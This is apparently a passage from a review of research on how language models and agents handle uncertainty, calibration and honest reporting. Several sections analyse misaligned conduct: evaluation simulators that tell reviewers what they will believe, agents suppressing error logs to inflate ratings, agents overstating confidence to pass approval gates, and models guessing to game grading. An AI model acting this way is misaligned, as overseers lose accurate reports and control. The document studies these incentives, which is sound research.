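The test also gives a prize only for red, so a model that expected the unknown urn to be mostly black would make the same choice. Only a second bet with the prizes reversed could rule this out, as with the agents trained on marbles.

Tak and colleagues then tried to simulate sadness in the models, because earlier studies had found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. The researchers also derived a vector from sad and neutral texts and added it to the models' internal activity. This made Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo3 choose the known urn less often, while Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

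Tak and colleagues interpret the vector's effect on Qwen3-4B and Olmo3 as a move towards neutrality. But a model that no longer follows the task will also tend to choose each urn half the time. In the tests with known odds, strong vectors, there for fear, made Qwen3-4B respond less to expected value. Offering a clearly worse known urn would help distinguish these explanations, because a neutral model would reject it and a confused one might not.

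### A preference or a memory?

Ellsberg's problem appears in many textbooks, usually with the remark that most people prefer the urn with known odds. A model trained on them may choose that urn even if it has no general tendency to avoid unknown odds.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put classic psychology questions to the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families of models. In each family, they compared an older model with a small and a large version of a newer one. Six questions concerned preferences, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how to update a probability. Newer and larger models tended to answer the preference questions more like humans. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models tended to be more rational. Gemini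 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computation improve their beliefs. Memorized textbook material could also produce this pattern. Textbooks report what most people choose in questions about preferences but give the correct answers to questions about probability, so a larger model that had memorized more of both would look more human on the first kind of question and more rational on the second.

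The results of two of the researchers' other tasks are harder to explain by recall. In one, the models forecast the next values of a random series. Small models overestimated how much each value carried over into the next, while large models were nearly accurate. In the other, the models decided how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart. Visually striking features of the chart, which also influence people, influenced larger models more than smaller ones. So size seems to affect more than memory, but neither task involves unknown odds.

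A better test of ambiguity aversion would replace urns and coloured balls with a bet inside a real task. Suppose an agent partway through a programming task can win extra tool calls by betting that a randomly chosen file has a particular format. It can draw the file from batch A, where 24 of the 50 files have the winning format, or from batch B, where the mix is unknown. The agent faces this choice in two separate conversations, with format X winning in one and format Y in the other. Batch B is the same in both, while batch A is replaced so that 24 of its files again have the winning format. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single probability for batch B would justify choosing batch A both times. Each of these choices also gives up some expected reward, which a choice between two tied urns would not.

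The tester would have to fix the contents of batch B before choosing the winning format, and tell the agent so, because an agent that suspects a trick has an ordinary reason to avoid unknown odds. Each conversation should allow only one draw, since an agent that can draw again may try batch B just to learn about it. The extra tool calls have to affect whether the agent finishes its task. The tester should also ask separate copies of the model whether the problem reminds them of a known experiment, and discard any wording that does. If the model still chose batch A across many of the remaining wordings, recall of the experiment would be a poor explanation.

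### Does the stated probability guide the decision?

The urn test records models' choices but does not ask them for probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected both choices and probabilities and checked whether they were consistent. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. They then gave the model the same description in a separate conversation, so that its first answer could not influence its second, and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

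It is hard to say which decision fits a probability of, say, 30%, because nobody knows how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues therefore make no assumption about that. They ask whether *any* roughly rational agent who believed the reported probabilities could have made the model's decisions. Such an agent chooses a probability λₐ for each action a so as to maximise

Σₐ λₐ · E[u(a, θ)] − C(λ),

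where θ is whether the patient has the condition, u is the value of each action in each case, and the expectation uses the agent's belief about θ. The term C allows for some randomness in the agent's choices. Any agent of this kind has two properties that an outsider can test.

The first is that its belief contains everything it knows about θ that affects its decision. Among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should therefore add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 50 patients, 25 of whom are ill, and rules it out in the other 50, 5 of whom are ill. The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the decisions contain information about who is ill that the reports leave out. Predicting illness from the report alone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the decision as well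 reduces the error by 19%, to 0.17.

The researchers calculated the same kind of reduction for four sets of cases, each with 200 cases and five repetitions. Two sets came from real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two from probability models that a pediatrics expert built for fever and crying. The table gives the percentage reduction in squared error from adding the decision.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
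|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 |

In all 16 combinations, a separate statistical test found some information in the decisions that was missing from the reports, and recalibrating the reports did not close this gap. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is true on average, but for heart disease DeepSeek R1 had a larger discrepancy than Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model overall.

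A discrepancy can appear even when a model is not hiding what it knows. If the model rounds its reports, or if they vary from one conversation to the next, a single report will miss some of the information behind a decision. A low score does not prove that a report is good, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score zero.

The second property is that decisions should shift with beliefs. As the reported probability of illness rises, the agent should move towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reported probabilities into five groups, from low to high, and checked whether any set of values for the actions would make the decisions shift in the right direction from each group to the next. The decisions clearly passed this test in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the shift could have been zero between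 some groups, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the decisions moved the wrong way at some point.

The tests can fail to detect agents that hold a range of probabilities. Such an agent might report a 30% chance of illness for two patients but decline to make a decision about the one with the wider range. The first test would detect this only if patients with wider ranges also had a higher or lower chance of being ill.

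Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probability again after telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error, a rule that favours honest reports. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this announcement changed the reports about as much as simply asking again did. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed much more. A change suggests that a model's reports were not honest or that its belief was not stable. No change is only weak evidence of honesty, because the models received no score and may have ignored the announcement.

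The probabilities a model reports can guide its decisions and still contradict each other. Its probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it gives if some further detail about the patient is true and if it is false, weighted by how likely it considers each case. The models broke this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the true frequencies did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

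### Forecasting their own success

When an agent takes on a long task, its reward often depends on whether its own attempt will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models act on their beliefs about this. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A contract paid an imaginary $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one, so an agent that maximises expected reward should accept if its probability of success is above one half. The model estimated that probability with each decision and saw its result after each attempt. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while a model that knew which ones it could complete would have earned 50 cents per contract offered.

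Every model was overconfident, and each still predicted success more than half the time after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, but its stated probability of success fell much less than its acceptance rate.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their stated probabilities, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was risk-averse. But they used these same choices to estimate how much risk each model would accept. A model that states a high probability and declines the contract therefore counts as risk-averse, even though it may be acting on a lower probability than it states. The first of Yamin and colleagues' tests could help distinguish these explanations. If contracts that the model accepted turned out better than contracts it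 declined at the same stated probability, its choices would reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

Longer tasks give an agent more evidence about how it is doing, but its forecasts of success often don't improve. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and asked for a new forecast after each tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

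Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder problems and newer models. They sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, on which a typical solution changes about four files. For each attempt, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several stages. Each cell in the table gives the average forecast, followed by the *expected calibration error*. This is the gap between average confidence and success rate within groups of forecasts of similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

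| Forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70%, 0.35 | 99%, 0.77 | 64%, 0.38 |
| Three quarters through | 47%, 0.19 | 67%, 0.54 | 17%, 0.21 |
| Reviewing the finished code | 73%, 0.42 | 77%, 0.66 | 61%, 0.37 |
| Reviewing it to find bugs | 61%, 0.30 | 62%, 0.53 | 47%, 0.24 |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

The forecasts dropped during the attempt, and Claude's even fell below its success rate. But they dropped by similar amounts whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so the drop was little help in predicting which attempts would fail. The forecasts rose again once the copy saw finished code. Before the attempt, a success received a higher forecast than a failure 62% of the time for GPT, 53% for Gemini and 64% for Claude, where guessing would give 50%. After the copy had seen the code, the figures were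 58%, 51% and 55%. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code distracts the copy from how hard the task was, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

Forecasting 27% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.20, better than any of the forecasts made before or after the attempt. The lowest score among those was 0.26, for Claude when it looked for bugs. An agent can't know its success rate on a new kind of task in advance, but it could learn the rate from its record. Barkan and colleagues' models could see such a record and still remained overconfident.

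These models date from around the end of 2025, but overconfidence also appears in later work and on other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.46. That error is almost exactly the difference between the two averages, so the agents were too confident at nearly every confidence level they expressed. The agents received no reward for any of these forecasts, so the overconfidence can't be a response to such a reward.

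Training or a change of prompt can reduce such errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) showed that training lowered a small model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the error for all three models. The prompt lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for working and faulty code, so GPT became more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart. Adjusting its original forecasts with a simple formula reduced the error further, to 0.01. The prompt lowered Claude's forecasts by 16 points for faulty code and 8 for working code, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. If those differences persist in a larger sample, looking for bugs gave these two models information that adjusting their original forecasts could not provide.

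## Guessing or admitting ignorance: how grading shapes reports

When a language model answers a question, its reward often depends on whether the answer is right, which the model can't observe. It can only judge how likely its answer is to be right, then either give it or admit that it doesn't know. Which choice brings more reward depends on how the grader treats wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual grading rewards guessing, and that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

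When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer that is right with probability p earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Even guessing a date at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never a best response, whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept.

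The same rule distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. Right-or-wrong grading puts the guesser ahead by 64 to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the other model gave none.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The researchers conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

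The review is good evidence that the incentive exists but weaker evidence of how much it affects models. A benchmark affects models only if developers use it to train or select them, and Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different grading rules.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

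p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is the pump agent's threshold L / (G + L) again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
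|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds. With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the earlier example would score 28, and the model that admits ignorance would still score 60.

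India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind. Researchers had also used them in tests for hallucination, but mostly without mentioning them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues think the prompt should include the threshold, so that one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. When the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess whether to build a cautious model, which scores better if the penalty is high, or a bolder one, which scores better if it is low.

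This also gives a way to test a model without asking it for a probability. The tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and compares how often the model answers, and how often it is wrong, at each one. At a threshold of 0.9, fewer than 10% of its answers should be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration* and leave open whether existing models have it.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to what a prompt seems to reward. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same tasks with prompts that praised either caution or competence. Praise for caution led to fewer confident errors and more hedging, while praise for competence led to shorter and riskier answers. But the study tested only one model and varied the wording of the prompt rather than the scoring, so it doesn't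 show that a model would apply a stated penalty correctly.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposal. It penalizes every error equally, whether the model gets a birthday or a drug dose wrong. It treats "I don't know" as the only way to express doubt, although a model could also leave out a detail it is unsure of and say, correctly, that the birthday is "sometime in autumn". It does not distinguish an answer given with a confidence of 0.76 from one given with 0.99. Letting a model search the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails.

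### Do models have to make things up?

Grading can explain why models keep guessing, but they make things up before anyone has graded them. A *base model*, the product of the first stage of training, has only learned to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that the model would usually produce errors even if this text contained none.

Their proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Its test consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random errors. If *m* is the share it misjudges, the share of the model's own output that is wrong is at least

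2m − |V| / |E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid responses. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. The last term, δ, compares the model's output with its training data. It is the difference between the two in the share of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of miscalibration, but it concerns the probabilities with which a model produces text, not the confidence it states. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of those probabilities would improve the fit.

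If nothing in the data helps to tell a person's birthday from other dates, the judge does little better than chance. Then m is close to one half, and nearly all the birthdays that the model produces for such people are wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses facts that appear once because their share indicates how many other facts never appeared at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The exact bound subtracts correction terms. When δ is zero, these total about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and about 12 with a million, so the estimate is useful only for very large data sets.

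The result applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable for all models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, though its output would imitate human text poorly.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable. They list every possible model and every possible question, and define the correct answer to question i as something other than model i's output, so every model is wrong at least once. But this construction also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it defines some other answer as correct. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model has to make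 false claims. Whether guessing is avoidable remains a question about training and incentives.

### Training that pays for calibrated confidence

Many reasoning models learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward encourages guessing just as a benchmark does, and it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and added a Brier penalty to the reward:

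R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting q = p, its real chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.09 on average if it reports 0.3 and loses 0.4 on average if it claims certainty.

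Rewarding only calibration would not work, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The reward for correctness has to be large enough to make this a losing strategy. It always is with the Brier score, but may not be with the logarithmic score, which is also a proper rule. Under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, reported honestly, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper rule with bounded scores avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. For example, the logarithmic score would need a reward of about 5 points for a right answer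 if reports had to lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested each trained model on its own kind of task and on others it had not trained on. The table shows accuracy followed by expected calibration error.

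| Training | Same kind of task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA:* none | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| *Mathematics:* none | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

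The Brier term sharply reduced calibration error and had little effect on accuracy. The model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, so it must have claimed near certainty for almost every answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as harmful to calibration, which was true on tasks not used in training. On the training tasks, calibration error fell, because a model that always claims certainty looks better calibrated as it gets more answers right.

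Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering the model's confidence overall. A model that reported 62% for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model's confidence was somewhat informative, since a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. On other tasks, an error of 0.21 is still large enough to mislead a user. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in separate attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

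The new reward reduced error much more than a prompt did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. On HotpotQA, such a predictor had a calibration error of 0.07, nearly as good as that of the model trained with the Brier term. In mathematics, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the Brier-trained model. A version of the Brier-trained model that was first trained on 500 examples of written-out uncertainty also reached 78%, with a calibration error of 0.08. But its accuracy on other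 tasks fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra step caused it to lose some of its general knowledge.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score instead:

R = log q if the answer is right, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong.

Because the rule is proper, the model scores best by reporting its real confidence. The reward does not favour right answers, so to prevent deliberate mistakes, the researchers had the model write its answer first, then treated that answer as fixed and trained only the statement of confidence. The optimum is therefore calibrated, and accuracy should stay roughly the same, though it could shift a little because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. The model reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so even perfect training would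 calibrate it only to about the nearest tenth. The researchers also kept q in the formula slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Before training, the model answered 63% correctly with a calibration error of 0.35. Sampling several answers and using their agreement as the confidence reduced the error to 0.11 without training, but required several runs per question. They report that their training method greatly improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

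Neither reward teaches a model to say "I don't know". Under Damani and colleagues' formula, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average if the model reports a confidence of 0.1, while a response certain to be marked wrong earns nothing. So the model keeps guessing but reports its confidence in each guess, and the user can decide which to ignore. This is more flexible than a fixed threshold because someone looking for quiz ideas can accept a lower confidence than someone checking a prescription.

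### Truthful answers and honest answers

All these schemes require someone who knows the right answer, but developers also want to ask models about things they cannot check themselves. A fact is *latent* for the developers if they can't observe it directly. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of finding a way to train a capable model that honestly reports what it believes, including about latent facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem.

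They call an answer *truthful* if it matches the actual state of the world, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it has observed.

They illustrate the difference with football referees who have to call whether a player is offside. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside, so he is also honest but wrong. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but misunderstood how the linesmen's reports related to the facts.

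Suppose the referee earns a point for each call that an infallible video review later finds to be right. He then does best by making the call he thinks is more likely to be right, which is the honest one. This holds for both referees, although the suspicious one will earn fewer points. Rewarding true answers can therefore reward honesty even in an agent that is often wrong, as long as the reviewer knows the truth.

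Honest and truthful answers coincide completely only if the agent's observations settle the question with certainty and the agent understands its environment well enough to use them. Friedl and colleagues base this on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs nearly optimally however its surroundings change must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of them.

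An agent can be honest in this sense and still be guessing, because it has to name a value and can't abstain or state its confidence. If a model considers 30 September slightly more likely than any other date, it is honest when it gives that date as Kalai's birthday, even if the date has a 1% chance of being right. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because models usually assert facts in conversation instead of reporting probabilities. But a user then can't tell a near certainty from a weak guess.

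### When the evaluator can be wrong

If the reviewer doesn't always know the truth, the agent earns its reward for matching the reviewer's verdict. Whether honesty still earns the most reward depends on the kind of mistakes the reviewer makes.

Random grading mistakes do little harm. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the reviewer unpredictably picks the wrong one 10% of the time. An answer that the agent believes with probability p then earns 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p on average. This rises with p, so the more probable answer is still the better choice.

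Predictable mistakes, however, can reward dishonest reports. Suppose a model judges whether code works, and a human engineer checks its verdicts but usually misses timing bugs. The model finds such a bug and is 95% sure that the code is faulty, but it also thinks there is a 90% chance that the engineer will believe the code works. If the model earns one point for agreeing with the engineer and none otherwise, calling the code correct earns 0.9 points on average, and calling it faulty earns 0.1. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent could learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. Such an agent, which they call an *evaluation simulator*, reports what it expects the evaluator to believe.

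Human evaluators make predictable mistakes. For example, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. A model that learns from such ratings can earn higher ones by agreeing with raters even when they are wrong.

In an earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) found a related effect on behaviour rather than answers. When human raters see only part of what happens, training on their ratings can favour policies that look better than they are. They called this *deceptive inflation*. Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds 60% of the time, and the rater sees only the log. If the agent leaves error messages in the log, the rater approves 60% of its attempts. If it suppresses them, every log looks clean and the rater approves every attempt, although the agent succeeds no more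 often. The agent's gain depends on what the rater believes. A rater who knew that the agent suppressed errors would judge a clean log only 60% likely to mean success, so the agent would gain nothing.

Lang and colleagues also described *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true reward to make its good work visible. For example, a successful installation may be worth 1, but a rater who doubts that it worked may value it at 0.7. The agent can raise its rating to 0.9 by producing a detailed log that proves its success, but producing the log reduces its true reward from 1 to 0.9.

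Friedl and colleagues' main theorem shows that training only on questions the evaluator can judge perfectly can't guarantee honesty. Suppose the engineer sees only simple code in training and never makes a mistake. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict then give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only later, on code with faults that the engineer would miss. More training on simple code doesn't help, because both models would still give the same answers.

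The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training, and that the training process is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this outcome, so the "impossibility" in the title means that honesty can't be guaranteed.

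Most doubt about how far the result applies to real systems concerns indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as those a network can learn more easily. If a network that already has beliefs about code could report them more easily than it could model an engineer, training might usually produce honest agents. But human text contains many mistakes, so a language model may already be good at predicting what people will believe. Developers could also break the indifference deliberately by giving feedback on a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this but offer no solution.

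They also make the problem easier than it is in practice by assuming that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Without these assumptions, honesty would be harder to define and probably harder to train.

The same problem affects training for calibrated confidence. If a fallible evaluator decides what counts as right in Damani and colleagues' formula, the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be approved and reporting the probability of approval as its confidence, q. In the timing bug example, the model would call the code correct with a confidence of 0.9, although it thinks the code has only a 5% chance of working. Its reports would look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same engineer's verdicts.

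## When stated confidence decides whether an agent may act

Some overseers, like the pump's owner, let an agent act only if it reports enough confidence. A coding agent, for example, might have to report at least 80% confidence before it can change a program without review. The agent's report then affects whether it gets permission as well as how it is scored, so it can gain by overstating its confidence.

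Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this situation. For an action with a true chance of success p, an agent that reports r has an expected payoff of

w_C · S(r, p) + w_A · q(r) · R.

Here S is the expected value of a strictly proper score, q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves the action, and R is the task reward, a number from 0 to 1 that the agent receives only if the overseer approves. The weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and autonomy count.

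Suppose that S is the Brier score, the overseer approves any report of 0.8 or more, R is 1, w_C is 1 and w_A is 0.05. An agent with p below 0.8 can report p and do without approval, or it can report 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gains 0.05 but adds (0.8 − p)² to its expected Brier loss. Any other report is worse than one of these two. The agent therefore does better by inflating if

0.05 > (0.8 − p)²,

which is true when p is above 0.8 − √0.05, or about 0.576.

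| True chance p | Added Brier loss from reporting 0.8 | Net gain from reporting 0.8 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | −0.0400 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.80 |
| 0.79 | 0.0001 | 0.0499 | 0.80 |

Raising w_C to 5 would make honesty at least as good as exaggeration for an agent whose confidence is 0.7. But at any weight, an agent whose confidence is close enough to 0.8 would still gain by exaggerating, because the Brier loss from a small exaggeration is tiny and the gain from approval is not.

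A gate without a sharp threshold also causes inflation. Let the probability of approval equal the report, so that q(r) = r, and keep R at 1. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the report, the payoff is

−w_C (r − p)² + w_A r.

Its slope, −2w_C (r − p) + w_A, is zero when

r = p + w_A / (2w_C).

With the weights above, every agent inflates its report by 0.025, unless that would take the report past 1. Inflation is proportional to the gate's slope. If approval climbs evenly from 0 to 1 between reports of 0.7 and 0.9, the slope is 5, and an agent with a true chance of 0.75 reports 0.875. The amount also changes with the choice of strictly proper score. With the logarithmic score and q(r) = r, inflation is about 0.0125 at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero near 0 and 1. Honest reporting is optimal for every p only if the gate ignores the report, in which case the gate doesn't screen out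 anything.

All of this depends on the agent gaining from approval when the overseer would rather refuse. With R fixed at 1, the agent gains as much from an action that will probably fail as from one that will probably work. If an approved action instead earned 1 point for success and lost 4 for failure, approval would be worth w_A(5p − 4) to the agent. That is negative when p is below 0.8, so an agent with a confidence of 0.7 would have no reason to inflate it. Lovén and colleagues rule this case out by requiring task rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

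### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The trilemma concerns three goals. An agent is fully helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, fully calibrated if every confidence it reports equals the true chance of success, and fully autonomous if the overseer approves everything it does. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can meet all three if, on some share of tasks, the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. They assume that the agent knows its true chance of success and the overseer doesn't.

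The proof is short. On one of those tasks, an agent that is both fully helpful and fully calibrated selects the most rewarding action and reports its true chance, which is below the threshold. The overseer then refuses, so the agent isn't fully autonomous.

With a sharp threshold, an agent can meet any two of the goals. A coding agent that is 65% sure of a large rewrite can report 0.65 and wait for permission, or report 0.8 and go ahead. It can also make a smaller change that it is 95% sure of and report its confidence honestly, but only if a safe enough alternative exists.

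The proof doesn't use the payoff formula, so the theorem would hold even for an agent with no wish for autonomy. It is hardly surprising that an honest agent can't get approval for actions the gate exists to stop. The inflation formula is more informative because it shows when an agent gains from dishonesty and by how much.

The theorem also requires a stricter kind of calibration than usual. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.95 on half its tasks and 0.7 on the rest. If it reports 0.825 every time, it is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, and the overseer approves everything. Lovén and colleagues rule out this way around the theorem because the overseer learns nothing about the task at hand from such reports. But the agent would pass most tests of calibration, which compare average confidence with success rates.

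### Why use a threshold at all?

Lovén and colleagues show that, for the Brier score, a linear gate is a poor choice even though it inflates every report by a small, predictable amount. The probability of approval rises gradually with the true chance of success, so the overseer refuses some good actions and approves some bad ones.

With a threshold, the overseer can allow for inflation in advance. If they want to approve actions with a true chance of at least p₀, they should set the threshold at

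p₀ + √(w_A R / w_C).

For a p₀ of 0.8 and a w_A of 0.01, this threshold is 0.9. Agents whose true chance of success is between 0.8 and 0.9 inflate their reports to exactly 0.9, while those below 0.8 don't, because they would lose more than they gained by exaggerating that much. The overseer makes the right decision on every task, although many of the reports are false. Anyone who reads a report of 0.9 as the real chance of success will be too optimistic.

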